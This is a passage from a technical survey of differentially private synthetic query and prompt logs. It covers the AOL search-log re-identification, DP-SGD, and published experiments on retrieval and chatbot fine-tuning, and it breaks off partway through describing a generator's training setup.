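# Differentially private synthetic queries as a replacement for training on raw user logs

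## Query logs, differential privacy and the idea of a synthetic replacement

A differentially private synthetic query log is a collection of artificial search queries or chatbot requests. A language model writes them after learning from real ones, under a mathematical limit on how much any one record, or any one person's data, can affect the result. Researchers at Microsoft, Google and several universities have worked on the technique since about 2022 so that companies can learn from what users type without training each new product on their own words. The full proposal is to train one model on the stored log under that limit, then replace the log with the artificial queries when training every later model.

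### What the logs hold, and why developers want them

A raw log is a record of what users typed into a search engine or chatbot, with any clicks, ratings or replies attached. A typical search log entry contains a few words and the page the user opened. Chatbot logs hold longer text, often whole conversations, and may include pasted material that people would be unlikely to type into a search box, such as a contract, a medical letter or a bank account number.

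Developers want user logs because nothing else resembles them closely. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a long survey with mostly Google authors, points out that AI developers will soon have used most of the text that people have made public. It adds that substitutes tend to differ from real user data. Contractors paid to talk to an assistant are more articulate, more alike and more guarded than its customers. Search engines can also use logs to train deep retrieval systems, which match queries to documents by turning both into lists of numbers and looking for close neighbours. These systems learn from pairs of a query and a document that suits it. *Synthetic Query Generation for Privacy-Preserving Deep Retrieval Systems* (Carranza, Kurakin and colleagues, 2023) observes that the documents in such pairs are often public (articles, products, advertisements),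 while the queries can be personal.

### Why removing names is not enough

On 4 August 2006 the research arm of AOL, an American internet company, published some twenty million queries that more than 650,000 users had entered over three months. AOL meant the file for researchers and had replaced each account name with a number. It withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it. On 9 August, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) reported in the New York Times, in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, that they had traced that user's searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had searched for "numb fingers" and "60 single men". She had also searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the surname Arnold and homes sold in one subdivision (excerpted in Battelle, 2006, *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher*).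 A surname filter would have caught some of these queries but missed those about the landscapers and the subdivision. The blog post *The NY Times puts a face on one of AOL's victims* (2006) lists other users' searches, including some about depression and medical leave, or about a spouse who might be thinking of an affair.

That identification took two reporters and a telephone directory. Language models now do similar work at scale. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that identified users of the forum Hacker News, and participants in a set of anonymised interviews, from their text alone and with high precision. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how much the usual remedy of masking names helps. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews around public facts about real people, so that they knew the right answer in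 each case, and asked models with web search to name the subject. They then took a sample of transcripts whose subjects the models had identified, and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still found the right person in 85.3 per cent of the masked transcripts.

The people in that test were easier targets than most because they had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and had web pages to find. In 1,250 real anonymised interviews, Wen and Li found 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4 per cent. That figure is probably a better guide to an unselected group, though nobody can say how many people the models missed without knowing the true identities. A search log also gives an attacker months of one person's searches under one ID number, which a single interview does not.

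Keeping a query log private and publishing only the models trained on it does not by itself protect users, because models can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them. Ponomareva and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers recovered such passages by querying language models, and Carranza and colleagues note the same risk in the networks behind retrieval systems. Training on artificial queries written by a model does not by itself solve the problem, since a generator that has memorised a real query can reproduce it. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a common and dangerous misconception.

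### The definition of differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy (DP) in 2006, the year of the AOL release. DP is a property of the procedure that turns private data into an output. Nobody can look through a file of queries and see whether it is differentially private; one has to know how the file came about. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with ε read as epsilon and δ as delta, if for any two neighbouring datasets *D* and *D′*, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

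$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Neighbouring datasets are identical except for one record. The formula means that the probability of any result with that record in the data is at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus δ. The limit also holds with the two datasets swapped. If ε and δ were both zero, the output would not depend on that record or any other, so it would be useless.

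The factor grows quickly, from about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 to about 2.7 when ε is 1, about 55 when ε is 4 and close to 3,000 when ε is 8. Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below ten as reasonable and values below one as strong, but the formal guarantee is weak in the upper part of that range. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain query was in the log. Leaving δ aside, seeing the output can raise that estimate to at most 73 per cent when ε is 1 and 98 per cent when ε is 4. These are upper limits for an attacker who already holds every other record in the log and has large computing resources. A real attacker usually sees one output and little else, and so learns much less.

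The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Researchers set it below one divided by the number of records because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the inequality with a δ of about that size.

The privacy unit is what counts as one record. In a query log, it may be one query, one conversation or everything one user contributed, and the choice changes how much protection the same ε gives the person who typed the queries. Definitions of neighbouring datasets also vary. Some add or remove a record, while others replace one record with another. Ponomareva and colleagues consider the guarantee under replacement about twice as strong at the same ε. Two published values of ε are therefore comparable only if they use the same privacy unit and the same definition of neighbouring datasets.

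### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Researchers mostly use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) to train language models that satisfy the definition. Ordinary training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Each step computes a gradient for a batch of examples, which is a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The parameters are then moved slightly in the opposite direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, so one person's text can change the model a lot.

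DP-SGD limits the pull. The program draws a random batch of about *B* examples out of *N*, with the same chance *B*/*N* for each. It computes the gradient *g* of every example separately and clips it to a fixed length *C*:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert / C\right)} .$$

A gradient shorter than *C* stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length *C*. The program adds up the clipped gradients and then adds noise: to each entry of the sum, a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ times *C*, where σ is the noise multiplier. Finally it divides by *B* and moves the parameters θ against the result, at a learning rate η:

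$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big).$$

Take a toy model with two parameters and a batch of three examples, with *C* and σ both equal to 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| 3 | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The gradients add up to (5.7, 8.6) before clipping, nearly all of it from the third example, and to (0.3, 1.4) after clipping. If the noise is (0.9, −0.5), the noisy sum is (1.2, 0.9) and the average is (0.4, 0.3). With a learning rate of 0.1, the two parameters fall by 0.04 and 0.03. Without the third example, the clipped sum would have been (−0.3, 0.6), a distance of 1 from the sum that includes it. A shift of 1 is hard to detect when the noise has a typical size of 1 in each entry, whereas the unclipped shift of 10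 would have been easy to detect.

In such a small batch, the noise hides the general lesson as well as the individual's contribution. Real batches are far larger; Carranza and colleagues used 1,024 examples. The noise in the sum does not grow with the batch, so a direction shared by hundreds of examples soon outweighs it. A direction that only a few examples support may not, which is the source of the worry about rare requests. The choice of *C* does not affect the guarantee, because the noise grows in proportion to it, but it matters a good deal for quality. Carranza and colleagues explain that a low *C* removes too much of the information in the gradients, while a high one adds more noise than the model can learn through.

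Privacy accounting adds up the small privacy leaks from the thousands of steps in training. The crudest method sums the values of ε over the steps. Ten thousand steps at 0.01 each give a total of 100, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. A theorem called advanced composition uses the fact that the random losses partly cancel. For the same ten thousand steps, it gives a total of about 6.3 but adds one millionth to δ. Modern accounting software gets tighter results, in part because each example has only a small chance of being in any given batch. In practice, the developer chooses ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, and the software calculates the σ they require.

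### From a private model to a synthetic log

Text generated by a differentially private model is also private because of a rule called post-processing. If a procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, then anything computed from its output without going back to the private data also satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. To see why, suppose a computation *f* is applied to the output. The result lies in a set *S* exactly when the output lies in the set of values that *f* maps into *S*, and the DP inequality already holds for that set because it holds for every set of outputs. A developer who compared the synthetic queries with the raw log and kept the best matches would be using the private data again, and would have to account for the additional privacy loss.

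The pipeline relies on this rule. A company starts with a language model trained on public text but not on the log. It puts a short label, such as a product category or the document a query should find, in front of each record, then continues training the model on the labelled records with DP-SGD to produce a DP generator. Staff can then supply labels and generate as much text as they like, because sampling causes no further privacy loss. They use this text to train any number of downstream models, such as a search system or a chat assistant, by ordinary methods without added noise.

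The alternative to synthetic queries is direct DP training, in which the developer trains each downstream model on the raw log with DP-SGD, and every new model adds to the total privacy loss. With synthetic queries, engineers can also read the data, filter it and pay people to label it, which they could not safely do with the raw log. Once the generator has produced enough queries, they can delete it or block outside access to it so that outsiders cannot attack it.

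The number of queries with each label in the log is also private, so a strict deployment would add noise to those counts before using them to decide how many queries of each kind to generate. How well the pipeline works also depends on how many of the model's parameters one trains. Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024), in *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*, describe experiments at Google with a model of roughly 8 billion parameters. The best synthetic text came from LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, here with about 20 million parameters. Training all the parameters did worse, and so did training only 41 thousand. Their explanation is that training more parameters makes the gradient longer, so hiding one example takes more noise.

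### The papers of 2022

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues sketched the idea in 2019, and two papers established the method in October 2022. In one of them, *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on 1.9 million Yelp reviews at ε = 4. They generated 100,000 synthetic reviews with the largest version, trained classifiers on them to predict star rating and business type, and tested the classifiers on real reviews.

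| What the classifier learned from | Star rating, % correct | Type of business, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews, no privacy | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Synthetic reviews, generator without DP | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Synthetic reviews, generator with ε = 4 | 69.4 | 75.7 |
| Real reviews, direct DP training at ε = 4 | 70.1 | 76.4 |

Using synthetic text caused more of the loss than adding differential privacy did. The same was true, with larger losses, when Yue and colleagues repeated the experiment on a million pieces of private feedback from Microsoft customers. A classifier sorting the feedback into 45 classes scored 71.6 per cent with real text, 55.8 per cent with synthetic text generated without privacy, and 53.6 per cent with synthetic text generated with privacy. They attributed the drop to the smaller dataset and the large number of classes.

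In *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing*, Mattern, Jin and colleagues (2022) considered a slightly different use, in which a firm wants outside consultants to work on its customers' emails without reading them. They too fine-tuned GPT-2, on film and product reviews, and added a penalty for text that fitted the wrong label. At ε = 3, classifiers trained on their synthetic film reviews correctly judged the sentiment of 89.1 per cent of real ones, compared with 83.6 per cent for classifiers trained directly with DP and 90.9 per cent for those trained on real reviews without privacy.

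Direct DP training came out slightly ahead in one paper and well behind in the other, probably mostly because the datasets differed in size. Mattern and colleagues had 5,000 film reviews, which is few for a method that needs many examples to outweigh the noise. When Yue and colleagues cut their real reviews to 100,000, direct DP training on star ratings dropped to 66.9 per cent, below the synthetic route. A generator also draws on what it learned from public text, which helps most when private data is scarce. Given only 25 real film reviews, at ε = 3, Mattern and colleagues' generator still wrote text good enough for a classifier to reach 82.8 per cent, and very little of that can have come from the 25 reviews.

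Yue and colleagues also tested what DP adds to synthesis. They wrote five false reviews, each with an invented private detail such as a street address, and planted copies in the training data. With a hundred copies of each review, a generator without DP reproduced four of the five details in its output, while one with ε = 4 reproduced none. A model may memorize a detail without reproducing it in a sample, so they also ranked the planted detail among 10,000 similar ones by the probability each model assigned to it. With ten copies, the model without DP ranked it first, although the detail never appeared in its output. The DP model ranked it around 3,300th with ten copies and around 970th with a hundred. A model that had learned nothing about the detail would rank it near the middle, so the DP model had still learned something about it after a hundred copies. This might be expected, since the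 guarantee covers one record and the detail appeared in a hundred.

Researchers often use MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how closely a synthetic log as a whole resembles the real one, which classifier accuracy does not measure directly. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced the score in *MAUVE* (2021). A program converts each text in both sets into a list of numbers that reflects its content, sorts the texts into clusters and compares how the two sets are spread across the clusters. The score falls when the synthetic set contains text that would be unlikely in the real set or lacks text that is common there. The largest generator of Yue and colleagues scored 0.72 without DP and 0.61 with it, though MAUVE scores vary with the software that converts the texts and mean little outside a single comparison.

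### What the developer gives up

A company that adopts the recipe in full never trains its search engine or its assistant on the log. If the generator fails to learn or reproduce something, no later model can learn it from the generator's output, and further sampling will not recover what DP-SGD kept out. Yue and colleagues warned that under strong guarantees a generator is unlikely to produce the rare patterns in its data. Reviews are a mild test of this problem, because a model trained on the public web has already learned what an angry restaurant review sounds like. That training does not cover the name of a product that went on sale last week, or which of two answers a user clicked on. Supporters and critics of replacement disagree about how much of that kind of content the log holds, how much of it gets through a noisy generator, and whether the privacy is worth losing the rest.

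## The case for replacement in search: training retrieval systems on synthetic queries

The best published evidence for replacing a log with synthetic queries comes from search, and most of it comes from a single paper. Carranza and colleagues first circulated it in 2023 as *Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems with Synthetic Query Generation* and published a revised version in 2024 at NAACL, a language technology conference. They found that a retrieval system trained on private synthetic queries kept most of its quality, while one trained on the real queries with DP-SGD lost nearly all of it. This is an early result, and the generators came from Google's T5 family, which dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current language models.

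### How a retrieval system learns from queries

The retrieval system in the experiment is a dual encoder. It has one neural network for queries and one for documents, here with shared parameters, and each turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The search engine can compute the document embeddings in advance, then embed each query as it arrives and compare it with them. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

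The pairs in the log give the network right answers, but it also needs wrong ones. Finding plausible wrong documents for every query takes a lot of extra work, so developers often borrow them from the rest of the training batch. In a batch of pairs, document *d*ᵢ is the right answer to query *q*ᵢ, and every other document in the batch counts as a wrong one. The in-batch softmax loss for that query is

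$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q_i,d_i)}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal B}e^{\mathrm{sim}(q_i,d_j)}} ,$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and 𝓑 is the batch. The loss falls as the query moves closer to its own document and away from the others. Losses of this kind, which compare matching pairs with mismatched ones, are known as contrastive losses.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the first query has a similarity of 0.8 with its own document and 0.1 and 0.3 with the other two. The fraction is about 0.48 and the loss is 0.74. Adding a fourth pair whose document has a similarity of 0.7 with the first query raises that query's loss to 1.10, although neither the query nor its own document has changed.

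### Why direct DP training needs so much noise

With a contrastive loss, adding one record can change every gradient in the batch, because its document enters the denominator for every other query. This breaks the reasoning behind DP-SGD, which relies on one record shifting the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping length *C*. The sensitivity, meaning the largest shift that one record can cause, instead grows with the size of the batch, as Kong, Muñoz Medina and Ribero (2023) describe in *Differentially private optimization for non-decomposable objective functions*.

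The size of the bound is easy to work out, and Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, give it explicitly. At worst, the new record reverses each of the *B* gradients already in the batch. A gradient of length *C* that turns to point the opposite way has moved by 2*C*. The new record also brings a gradient of its own, of length *C* at most. The total is

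$$\Delta\le 2BC+C=(2B+1)\,C .$$

For a batch of 32 pairs, the noise has to be 65 times as large as in ordinary DP-SGD. Real records rarely reverse every gradient in a batch, but the privacy guarantee has to cover that worst case. Larger batches, the usual remedy for noise, do not help. If all *B* gradients pointed in the same direction, their sum would have length *BC*. The noise in each entry would have a standard deviation of σ(2*B*+1)*C*, which is slightly more than 2σ times that length for any batch size. With σ equal to 1, the noise in a single entry is about twice the length of the largest possible sum, and the model has millions of entries.

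Memory is a further obstacle. To compute the gradients in parallel, standard software needs a copy of the whole batch for every example in it, so memory use grows with the square of the batch size. Carranza and colleagues had to reduce the batch to 32 for direct DP training. A small batch also gives the model fewer wrong documents to compare with the right one, so it learns less effectively even without noise.

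### Writing one query for each document

The synthetic approach moves the private training to a different task, in which a language model learns to write a query from a document. The loss for each query-document pair depends only on that pair, so standard DP-SGD applies.

Carranza and colleagues tried this on MS MARCO, a public search dataset with 532,000 query-document pairs drawn from Bing's logs. They first fine-tuned T5 models under DP. The input was an instruction to generate a query, followed by the text of a document, and the target was the real query. They trained each model for thirty passes over the data, with an ε of 3, 8 or 16 and δ just below one in a million. They also trained one model without DP.

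They then sampled one query from each model for every document in the training set. They used nucleus sampling, which picks each next word only from the most likely candidates, here those that together made up 80 per cent of the probability. This made unusual words less likely to appear, independently of any effect of DP. Finally, they paired the synthetic queries with the original documents, which they treated as public, and trained a dual encoder on the pairs by ordinary methods.

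### Results on the Bing queries

The main measure is NDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It rewards a search system for placing suitable documents near the top. If a query has a single right document and the system puts it at rank *r*, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}\quad\text{for } r\le 10,$$

and zero if the document comes lower. First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. The reported figure is an average over all test queries. Recall@10 is simpler, and gives the share of queries for which the right document appears anywhere in the first ten.

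| What the retriever learned from | ε | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real queries | no DP | 0.2525 | 0.4098 |
| Synthetic queries | no DP | 0.2590 | 0.4192 |
| Synthetic queries | 16 | 0.2027 | 0.3342 |
| Synthetic queries | 8 | 0.1912 | 0.3196 |
| Synthetic queries | 3 | 0.1830 | 0.3108 |
| Real queries, direct DP training | 16 | 0.0523 | 0.0862 |
| Real queries, direct DP training | 8 | 0.0386 | 0.0649 |
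| Real queries, direct DP training | 3 | 0.0234 | 0.0388 |

At ε = 3, the retriever trained on synthetic queries found the right document for 31 per cent of test queries, compared with 41 per cent for the one trained on real queries and 4 per cent for the one trained directly with DP. Measured by NDCG@10, the synthetic-query retriever kept 72 per cent of the real-query retriever's quality at ε = 3 and 80 per cent at ε = 16. These losses are substantial for a search engine, but far smaller than those from direct DP training.

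With reviews and customer feedback, Yue and colleagues lost more accuracy by moving to synthetic text than by adding DP. In Carranza and colleagues' retrieval experiments, the whole loss came with DP. The retriever trained on synthetic queries without DP scored slightly higher than the one trained on real queries. Carranza and colleagues suggest that the generator either added knowledge from its public training or cleaned up untidy data. The advantage may also be chance, since it is less than 0.007 and each figure comes from a single training run. Other small differences in their results need the same caution, but a gap between 0.18 and 0.02 is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

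### Results on other search tasks

Carranza and colleagues also tested the retrievers on eleven collections from BEIR, a set of search benchmarks in different fields. The test was zero-shot, meaning the retrievers had no training on these collections. The figures below are NDCG@10, and both private methods used ε = 16.

| Collection and task | Real queries, no DP | Synthetic queries | Direct DP training |
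|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna, counter-arguments | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.213 |
| CQADupStack, duplicate forum questions | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.099 |
| DBpedia, people, places and things | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.127 |
| FiQA, financial questions | 0.226 | 0.214 | 0.087 |
| HotpotQA, questions needing two sources | 0.523 | 0.512 | 0.142 |
| NFCorpus, nutrition and medicine | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.133 |
| Quora, duplicate questions | 0.813 | 0.785 | 0.686 |
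| SciDocs, related scientific papers | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.079 |
| SciFact, evidence for scientific claims | 0.453 | 0.465 | 0.205 |
| TREC-COVID, research on the pandemic | 0.497 | 0.435 | 0.313 |
| Touché, arguments on disputed topics | 0.276 | 0.255 | 0.119 |
| Average | 0.381 | 0.367 | 0.200 |

On BEIR, the retriever trained on synthetic queries lost an average of only 4 per cent of the quality of the one trained on real queries, and it did better on two collections. On the Bing queries, at the same ε, the loss was 20 per cent. A retriever can probably learn the general skill of matching a question to a text almost as well from synthetic queries as from real ones, but learns less of what is particular to Bing's users. The BEIR result is therefore encouraging for a company that wants a good general retriever, while the 20 per cent loss is more relevant to one that wants to learn what its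 own customers are looking for.

### Poor imitations that still make useful training data

The synthetic queries did not resemble the real ones very closely. Carranza and colleagues measured the resemblance with MAUVE and repeated the experiment with T5 models of four sizes, from about 60 million parameters (Small) to about 3 billion (XL).

| Generator | ε | MAUVE | NDCG@10 of the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
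| T5-Base | no DP | 0.976 | 0.2590 |
| T5-Base | 16 | 0.372 | 0.2027 |
| T5-Base | 3 | 0.297 | 0.1830 |
| T5-Small | 3 | 0.230 | 0.1346 |
| T5-Large | 3 | 0.636 | 0.1833 |
| T5-XL | 3 | 0.712 | 0.1854 |

The smallest generator was clearly worse than the rest. Increasing the generator's size beyond T5-Base more than doubled the MAUVE score, which measures how closely the synthetic queries resemble real ones, but hardly improved the retriever. MAUVE is therefore a poor guide to how useful a synthetic log will be for search. A retriever can learn from an awkward query as long as the query fits its own document better than it fits the others in the batch.

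Some of the synthetic queries were very awkward. One document describes the cast of a children's television series with Mickey Mouse. The real query asked for the characters in the show, and T5-Base without privacy generated "the Mickey Mouse show cast". At ε = 3, the same model generated "what is in this code for dfr1 vs", which is unrelated to the document. T5-XL generated "issue with show by mickey mouse", which is ungrammatical but on the right subject.

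Another example is perhaps more worrying. The document explains how the respiratory system works, and the user had asked what the system is for. T5-Base generated a query about the system's parts instead, both at every privacy setting and when trained without privacy. The same passage answers both queries, so the change does little harm to the retriever. But the synthetic query no longer shows what the user wanted, and neither NDCG@10 nor a spelling check would detect this.

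### Planted secrets

An ε of 16 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of nearly nine million, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. The best private MS MARCO score and all the private BEIR results use this setting. Carranza and colleagues therefore also ran an empirical test. They added artificial records called canaries, each containing a random ten-digit number, to the training data and checked whether the generator revealed the numbers. In the three kinds of canary, the number stood alone, followed the query's own document, or followed an unrelated document.

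Without DP, 67 per cent of the numbers leaked when the data contained ten copies of each canary, and all leaked with a hundred. At ε = 16, none leaked in either case. The test also ranked the true number among 100 candidates by the probability the model assigned it. The model without DP ranked it first. The model with DP ranked it 43rd on average after ten copies and 32nd after a hundred. A model that had learned nothing about the number would average about 50th. Heavy repetition therefore had a slight effect even with DP, as it did with the false reviews that Yue and colleagues planted.

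From the attack's low success rate, Carranza and colleagues calculate only that ε is at least 0.015, far below the upper limit of 16 from the privacy accounting. The result is reassuring about this attack but doesn't rule out a better one, because a weak attack produces a low figure however much the model has memorised. The design is also odd because, as they describe the canaries, the secret number is in the document, while the generator learns to write the query, which is the part a company would want to protect.

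### Was direct training given a fair chance?

Carranza and colleagues call their own version of direct DP training naive, and it had several disadvantages. They ran a small hyperparameter search for the generator but none for the dual encoder, which reused the generator's clipping norm. Direct training also had a harder task at the same ε, because it protected whole examples, including documents, while the synthetic approach protected only the queries.

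Carranza and colleagues report the dual encoders' batch size inconsistently. In the main text, they write that the dual encoders used the same settings as the generator, whose batch size was 1,024, but that they had to reduce it to 32 for direct DP training. In an appendix, they give 32 as the dual encoder's batch size without distinguishing between ordinary and direct DP training. If the main text is right, the ordinary retrievers compared each query with 1,023 wrong documents at a time and the direct DP retriever with 31, so some of the gap between them comes from batch size rather than privacy. If the appendix is right, both used batches of 32 and batch size explains none of the gap.

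It may be possible to train a retriever directly with much less noise. In 2023, Kong and colleagues proposed Logit-DP, which clips the gradients of the individual similarity scores before combining them, so that sensitivity doesn't grow with the batch size. In their tests on small images, it performed almost as well as training without privacy. A rival method, DP-CLIP, adds up the gradients first and clips the total to length *C*. One record can then shift the result by at most 2*C*, but the signal from the entire batch is also limited to length *C*, however many examples agree.

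Li and colleagues reran both methods in 2026 on a harder task, matching images with written descriptions, and neither helped much. They then tested their own method, DP-GCL, which randomly splits each batch into small groups, compares each record only with others in its group, and clips each group's gradient separately to a norm of at most *C*. Each record now affects only one group, so the sensitivity is 2*C*. The signals from all the groups add up, so with a batch of about 8,192 records in 512 groups, the strongest possible signal is 512*C* instead of *C*.

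Smaller groups give each record fewer wrong answers to learn from, so group size is a compromise. Larger groups gave better results without noise, but under DP the best size was between 4 and 16 records. When Li and colleagues grouped only the comparisons or only the clipping, and did the other across the whole batch, accuracy barely improved or got worse.

The table gives their results at ε = 10 on a collection of pedestrian photographs. The score is how often the right description appeared among the first ten the model retrieved for a photograph.

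| Training on the private pairs | Right description in the first ten, % |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5 |
| DP-SGD applied directly | 14.2 |
| Logit-DP | 16.4 |
| DP-CLIP | 18.5 |
| DP-GCL | 65.9 |
| Ordinary training, no privacy | 87.9 |

Plain DP-SGD, the kind of baseline Carranza and colleagues used, left the model slightly worse than no training. DP-GCL reached three quarters of the non-private score and still scored 55.8 per cent at ε = 1. It ran in 2.9 hours, compared with 2.4 for plain DP-SGD and 72 for Logit-DP. On the three other collections of images and text, its scores at ε = 10 were lower, at 26 to 38 per cent, but well above those of the earlier methods.

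These results weaken the claim that contrastive losses rule out direct DP training. Synthetic queries also kept roughly three quarters of quality at similar values of ε, though the tasks and measures differ too much for a real comparison. Li and colleagues did not try their method on queries and documents, but the loss is almost identical, so the method has a fair chance of working there. Direct training can also avoid the contrastive loss. In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (2024), the model learns to write captions for images, a task that suits DP-SGD because its loss is a sum over individual examples. This is similar to learning to write queries for documents, except that the developer keeps the trained encoder instead of the text.

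Even with a strong direct method, each new retriever would add to the privacy loss, which synthetic queries avoid.

### Newer models and the missing comparison

Nobody appears to have repeated the MS MARCO experiment with a more recent generator, even though language models have improved so much. The closest work is *SYNAPSE* (2026), a system that lets organisations share experience of which software tools suit which requests. It generates private synthetic requests and adds them to the index that an AI agent searches when it needs a tool. In one setting, the share of new requests with the right tool in the top five results rose by about three percentage points. Because the synthetic requests were used as index entries rather than training data, the experiment provides little evidence about how well a retriever would learn from them. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented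 Generation (RAG)* (2025) replaces the private documents that a chatbot looks up before answering, not the training queries.

A modern generator would probably write fewer garbled queries, but it would also make it harder to tell what the log had contributed, which is already difficult with T5. Carranza and colleagues checked whether T5's public training text contained the test material. On average, they found exact copies of fewer than 1.9 per cent of the queries, mostly generic search terms, and of about 22 per cent of the documents. The model had therefore not memorised the queries, though pretraining had already taught it a good deal about the subjects and about how people ask questions. The direct DP retriever also started from a public T5 encoder, but it could not use that pretraining to generate half a million new training examples.

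The experiment did not include a retriever trained on queries from a public model that never saw the log. Such queries are easy to produce and pose no privacy risk to the people in the log, and researchers had been training retrievers on them since at least 2022. In *The Wisdom of Many Queries* (2026), a language model reads each document and writes up to twenty varied queries about it, without seeing examples of real searches. The real MS MARCO queries are shorter and more like strings of keywords than these generated queries, so a generator that has learned from a log might do better just by matching their style. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the synthetic queries' score of 0.1830 at ε = 3 depends on what the generator learned from Bing users' searches.

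## The case for replacement in chatbots: synthetic instructions for fine-tuning assistants

The strongest result for replacement in chat comes from *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, ICML 2024), in which an assistant trained on private synthetic requests did nearly as well as one trained on real ones. The experiment used Meta's first LLaMA models and Microsoft's small Phi-1.5, all from 2023, so the result provides little direct evidence about current assistants. Yu and colleagues also argue for replacing the log because people read users' requests before any model trains on them, a reason that does not depend on how well the synthetic text performs.

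### Annotators read the prompts

After a language model has learned from general text, companies usually turn it into an assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to users' requests, which researchers often call prompts or instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The assistant then answers more prompts, and training adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

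Both stages work best with prompts from real users, and both traditionally rely on contractors, called annotators, to read the prompts and write or compare answers. DP-SGD limits what the finished model can reveal, but not what annotators see. A company could train its assistant on users' prompts and report a small ε even though contractors had read every prompt.

With synthetic prompts, annotators see only the DP generator's output. The post-processing rule also covers their answers, because they add their own knowledge and nothing from the log. This advantage over direct DP training would remain even if direct methods became more accurate. It matters less to a company that uses another model to write and compare the answers, since nobody then needs to read the prompts. Yu and colleagues did this in their experiments to save money.

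### Personal details that survived cleaning

Companies can try to remove personal details from prompts before anyone reads or trains on them. OpenAI asked its annotators to do this for an early assistant, but the annotators had to see the details to remove them. Software can remove details without a person seeing them, but it misses some. Yu and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, which was much better at this than earlier tools, missed some personal information in more than 20 per cent of documents.

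Yu and colleagues then looked for personal details in a public dataset of 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two models and choose the better answer. The dataset's creators wrote that they had made their best efforts to remove every conversation containing personally identifiable information. After dropping duplicates and very short prompts, Yu and colleagues had 12,472 prompts left. They used GPT-3.5 to flag names, contact details, places, organisations, job titles and dates that might relate to real people. It flagged more than 6,000 passages in more than a fifth of the prompts.

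Many of these were false alarms, such as the names of characters in *The Great Gatsby*, so the researchers checked 150 passages in each of the six categories by hand. The share they judged sensitive ranged from 20.7 per cent for names to 41.3 per cent for job titles, which implies at least 1,200 sensitive passages in a file that anyone could download. One user had pasted in a medical report and asked for the date of service and the name of the provider. Another asked for an Italian translation of a business email that named the sender, the sender's job and the company.

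A job title alone rarely identifies anyone, so the count includes some fairly harmless passages. It also leaves out whatever GPT-3.5 missed, because nobody checked the unflagged passages.

### Fine-tuning the generator

For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots from April to August 2023. They kept only the first prompt of each English conversation and dropped conversations that contained redacted names or that a moderation tool had marked as inappropriate. They then removed duplicates, near-duplicates and more than 16,000 formulaic requests for texts about the chemical industry. About 200,000 prompts remained, of which 180,000 became the private training set.

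The privacy unit was one prompt, so a prompt that a user had sent to ten models would have counted as ten records if the researchers had kept duplicates. Removing them made the guarantee more meaningful, but it also removed information about how often people sent each prompt, which a company might want to know. The researchers also left out conversations with redacted names, which probably excluded many of the most personal prompts and made the private data tidier than an ordinary chatbot log.

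They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA with LoRA, training about 13 million added parameters. They used DP-Adam, a variant of DP-SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Training took ten passes over the data in batches of 4,096, at an ε of 2.86 or 5.94 and a δ of 5 × 10⁻⁷. LLaMA's public training text predates the conversations, so it could not have included them. Each generator then produced one million prompts without guidance from labels or topics.

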